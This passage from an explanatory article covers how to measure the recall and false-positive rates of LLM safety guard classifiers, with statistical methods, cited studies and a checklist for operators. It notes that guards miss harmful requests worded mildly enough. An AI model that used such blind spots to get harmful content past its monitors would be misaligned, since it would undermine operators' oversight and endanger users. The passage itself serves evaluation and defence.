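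The comparison still somewhat favours Bielik Guard, because its makers ran the test and used the smallest Qwen3Guard. It is also unclear whether they counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as a flag, which would have lowered its precision.

A more important gap is that nobody labelled the prompts that every guard passed, so recall is unknown. However, the earlier version of Bielik Guard found 74 violations of the same policy, so the current version missed at least eight, and its recall is at most 89% and could be much lower. The two versions differ only in a correction to the threshold for crime, which cut recall from 70% to 56% on a collection of 520 harmful prompts, nearly all about crime.

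That collection also shows the problem with testing on almost no harmless text. Górski and colleagues calculated that a program that labelled every text in their test portion only as crime would have an F1 of 0.91 across all categories. When they used the collection to set their guard's thresholds, the guard flagged every harmless text as crime. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a detector that tracks how risk builds up over a conversation. With a threshold chosen on one test collection, the detector flagged all 120 harmless chats from another source, but with a threshold from a different collection, it flagged none of about 1,000. We can learn little about the detector itself from either threshold, and an operator who copied the first one would have blocked harmless chats along with harmful ones.

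### Similar F1, different recall

Two guards with the same F1 can perform very differently once the operator limits false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues at Reflection AI compared their company's Iris Content Guard with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model given the same policy. Both classified 1,479 harmful and 1,716 harmless requests.

| Measure | Iris Content Guard | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
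|---|---|---|
| F1 at the default setting | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| Harmless requests flagged at the default setting | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| Recall when at most 10% of harmless requests are flagged | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| Recall when at most 5% of harmless requests are flagged | 78.6% | 46.6% |

An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 10% of harmless requests has little reason to prefer either model. If the limit is 5%, DeepSeek misses more than half of the harmful requests. Like other models that reason first, it gives few intermediate scores, so a stricter threshold discards many correct flags. Asking DeepSeek to reason less raised its recall at the 5% limit to 55.1%.

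Even a 5% false-positive rate is far too high for most services. In the earlier example of a million replies, 5,000 of them harmful, it would produce almost 50,000 false alarms. Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of harmful replies at that limit, but in the example only about one flag in 12 would be correct. An operator might need a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and the Iris test is too small to measure recall at that rate. With 1,716 harmless requests, a 0.1% limit allows only one false alarm, so one oddly worded request would determine the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

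### How many texts are enough

If a guard flags none of *n* harmless texts, its true false-positive rate is probably below 3/*n*. To see why, call the true rate *p*. The chance of no false alarms in *n* independent texts is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*np*</sup>,

which is 5% when *np* is about 3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, a result with no false alarms would be less likely still. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

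XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a guard that flags none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 1.2%, or 12,000 false alarms per million harmless texts. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, an operator would need to test 6,000 harmless texts without a single false alarm. A guard with a true rate of exactly 0.05% would pass that test only one time in 20, so a larger sample that allows a few false alarms is better.

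Recall is harder to measure because violations are rare. In Stamatis and colleagues' study, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model that the company uses to audit conversations had flagged all six, for a recall of 100%, but with six cases the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%.

The chatbot had also given crisis resources in all six conversations that involved such a risk. With only six to judge from, it could still be failing in up to 46% of such conversations. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.5%, but that is a share of all 600 conversations, including the 594 that involved no such risk.

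In the million-reply example, the guard correctly flags 4,500 replies and leaves 985,550 unflagged. If the operator labels 5,000 of the unflagged replies and finds three harmful ones, the best estimate is that 0.06% of unflagged replies are harmful. That implies about 590 missed replies and a recall of 88%. But with only three harmful replies found, the 95% interval for the share is wide, from about 0.012% to 0.175%.

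| Share of unflagged replies that are harmful | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 122 | 97% |
| 0.060% | 591 | 88% |
| 0.175% | 1,727 | 72% |

After reading 5,000 replies, the operator knows only that recall is probably between 72% and 97%. Labelling 50,000 replies and finding 30 harmful ones would narrow this range to between 84% and 92%, but the labelling would take more than 400 hours at half a minute per reply. The calculation also treats the 4,500 correct flags as a known figure, but the operator would have to estimate that number by labelling a sample of the flagged replies.

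These formulas assume that the texts are independent. Fifty messages from one person are not, since a guard that misclassifies one message because of the person's slang will probably misclassify others for the same reason. The operator should therefore sample people or whole conversations and calculate intervals from the number of people or conversations, not the number of messages.

### Sampling by score

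An operator can estimate misses more precisely with the same amount of labelling by taking more texts from the scores where misses are most likely. It sorts the unflagged texts into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and multiplies the share of violations in each sample by the number of texts in that band. Adding the results for all bands gives an estimate of the total number of misses.

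Suppose the operator splits the unflagged replies into two bands, the 35,550 with the highest scores and the other 950,000. The operator labels 1,400 replies from the upper band and finds 16 violations, then labels 3,600 from the lower band and finds none. The upper band contains about 16/1,400 × 35,550 = 406 missed violations, with a 95% interval of roughly 230 to 660. The operator now knows that hundreds of violations score just below the threshold, and can calculate whether lowering the threshold would be worth the extra false alarms.

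The lower band is still a problem because, even with no violations found in 3,600 replies, the rate could be as high as 3/3,600, which would mean nearly 800 more misses in a band of 950,000. Karne's results suggest that a guard can give very low scores to harmful requests if the wording is mild enough. An operator who skipped this band because violations there seem so unlikely would not find those misses.

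Lin and colleagues reduced their labelling by about 60% by treating messages with very low Perspective scores as harmless without reading them. In their trial, this rule would have missed one of 48 toxic messages, or about 2%, with a 95% interval extending to 11%. This matters when measuring a guard's recall on the collection, because some of the violations it should catch may be among the messages that nobody read.

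A different detector can help find cases that the guard wrongly scores low. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model read each of 20,000 conversations four times, looking for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that only the model had flagged and confirmed that the guard had missed 80. Even if all 456 of the guard's flags in the 20,000 conversations were correct, its recall on them was at most 85%.

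To check whether their threshold for review was too high, the team also looked at 318 conversations that the model had flagged in only one or two of its four readings. They found no case in which a user at risk got no crisis resources, so the rate of such failures among conversations flagged once or twice is probably below 0.94%. They used the random sample of 600 to check the conversations the model had not flagged. Combining a targeted search with a random sample is a good design for studying any rare violation.

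The study also shows that a guard's miss isn't always a failure of the whole system. In 77 of the 80 conversations the guard missed, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway.

### A checklist for operators

Before relying on a guard to screen what people write freely, an operator should be able to do the following:

1. Draw a random sample of recent messages and replies from the service itself, and check that none of it is in the guard's training data. Keep attacks and model-written prompts in separate sets, because mixing them in would distort the base rate.
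2. Write down the policy and give the same version to the annotators and, if it can read one, the guard. For manipulation, also give annotators the system prompt and the relevant facts, such as how many hotel rooms are left.
3. Have at least three people label each text, keep every label, and find out why they disagree before taking a majority vote.
4. Report recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold that the service will use, with a 95% interval for each. Include the base rate, the precision that results from it, and the number of texts for which the guard returned no verdict.
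5. Report recall separately for requests that the model would have answered, since those are the misses that reach users.
6. Repeat the results for each language and each large group of users. Showing a false-positive rate below 1% takes at least 300 harmless texts per group, and reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 15% takes nearly 700 per group.
7. Test the action as well as the verdict. For warnings, compare people's decisions with and without them, and include honest replies so that the trial can detect good advice that people reject. For blocks and fallback, follow up a sample of users with harmless requests to find out whether they got the help they needed.
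8. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the guard or the policy, and at regular intervals, because users' language and attackers' methods change too.
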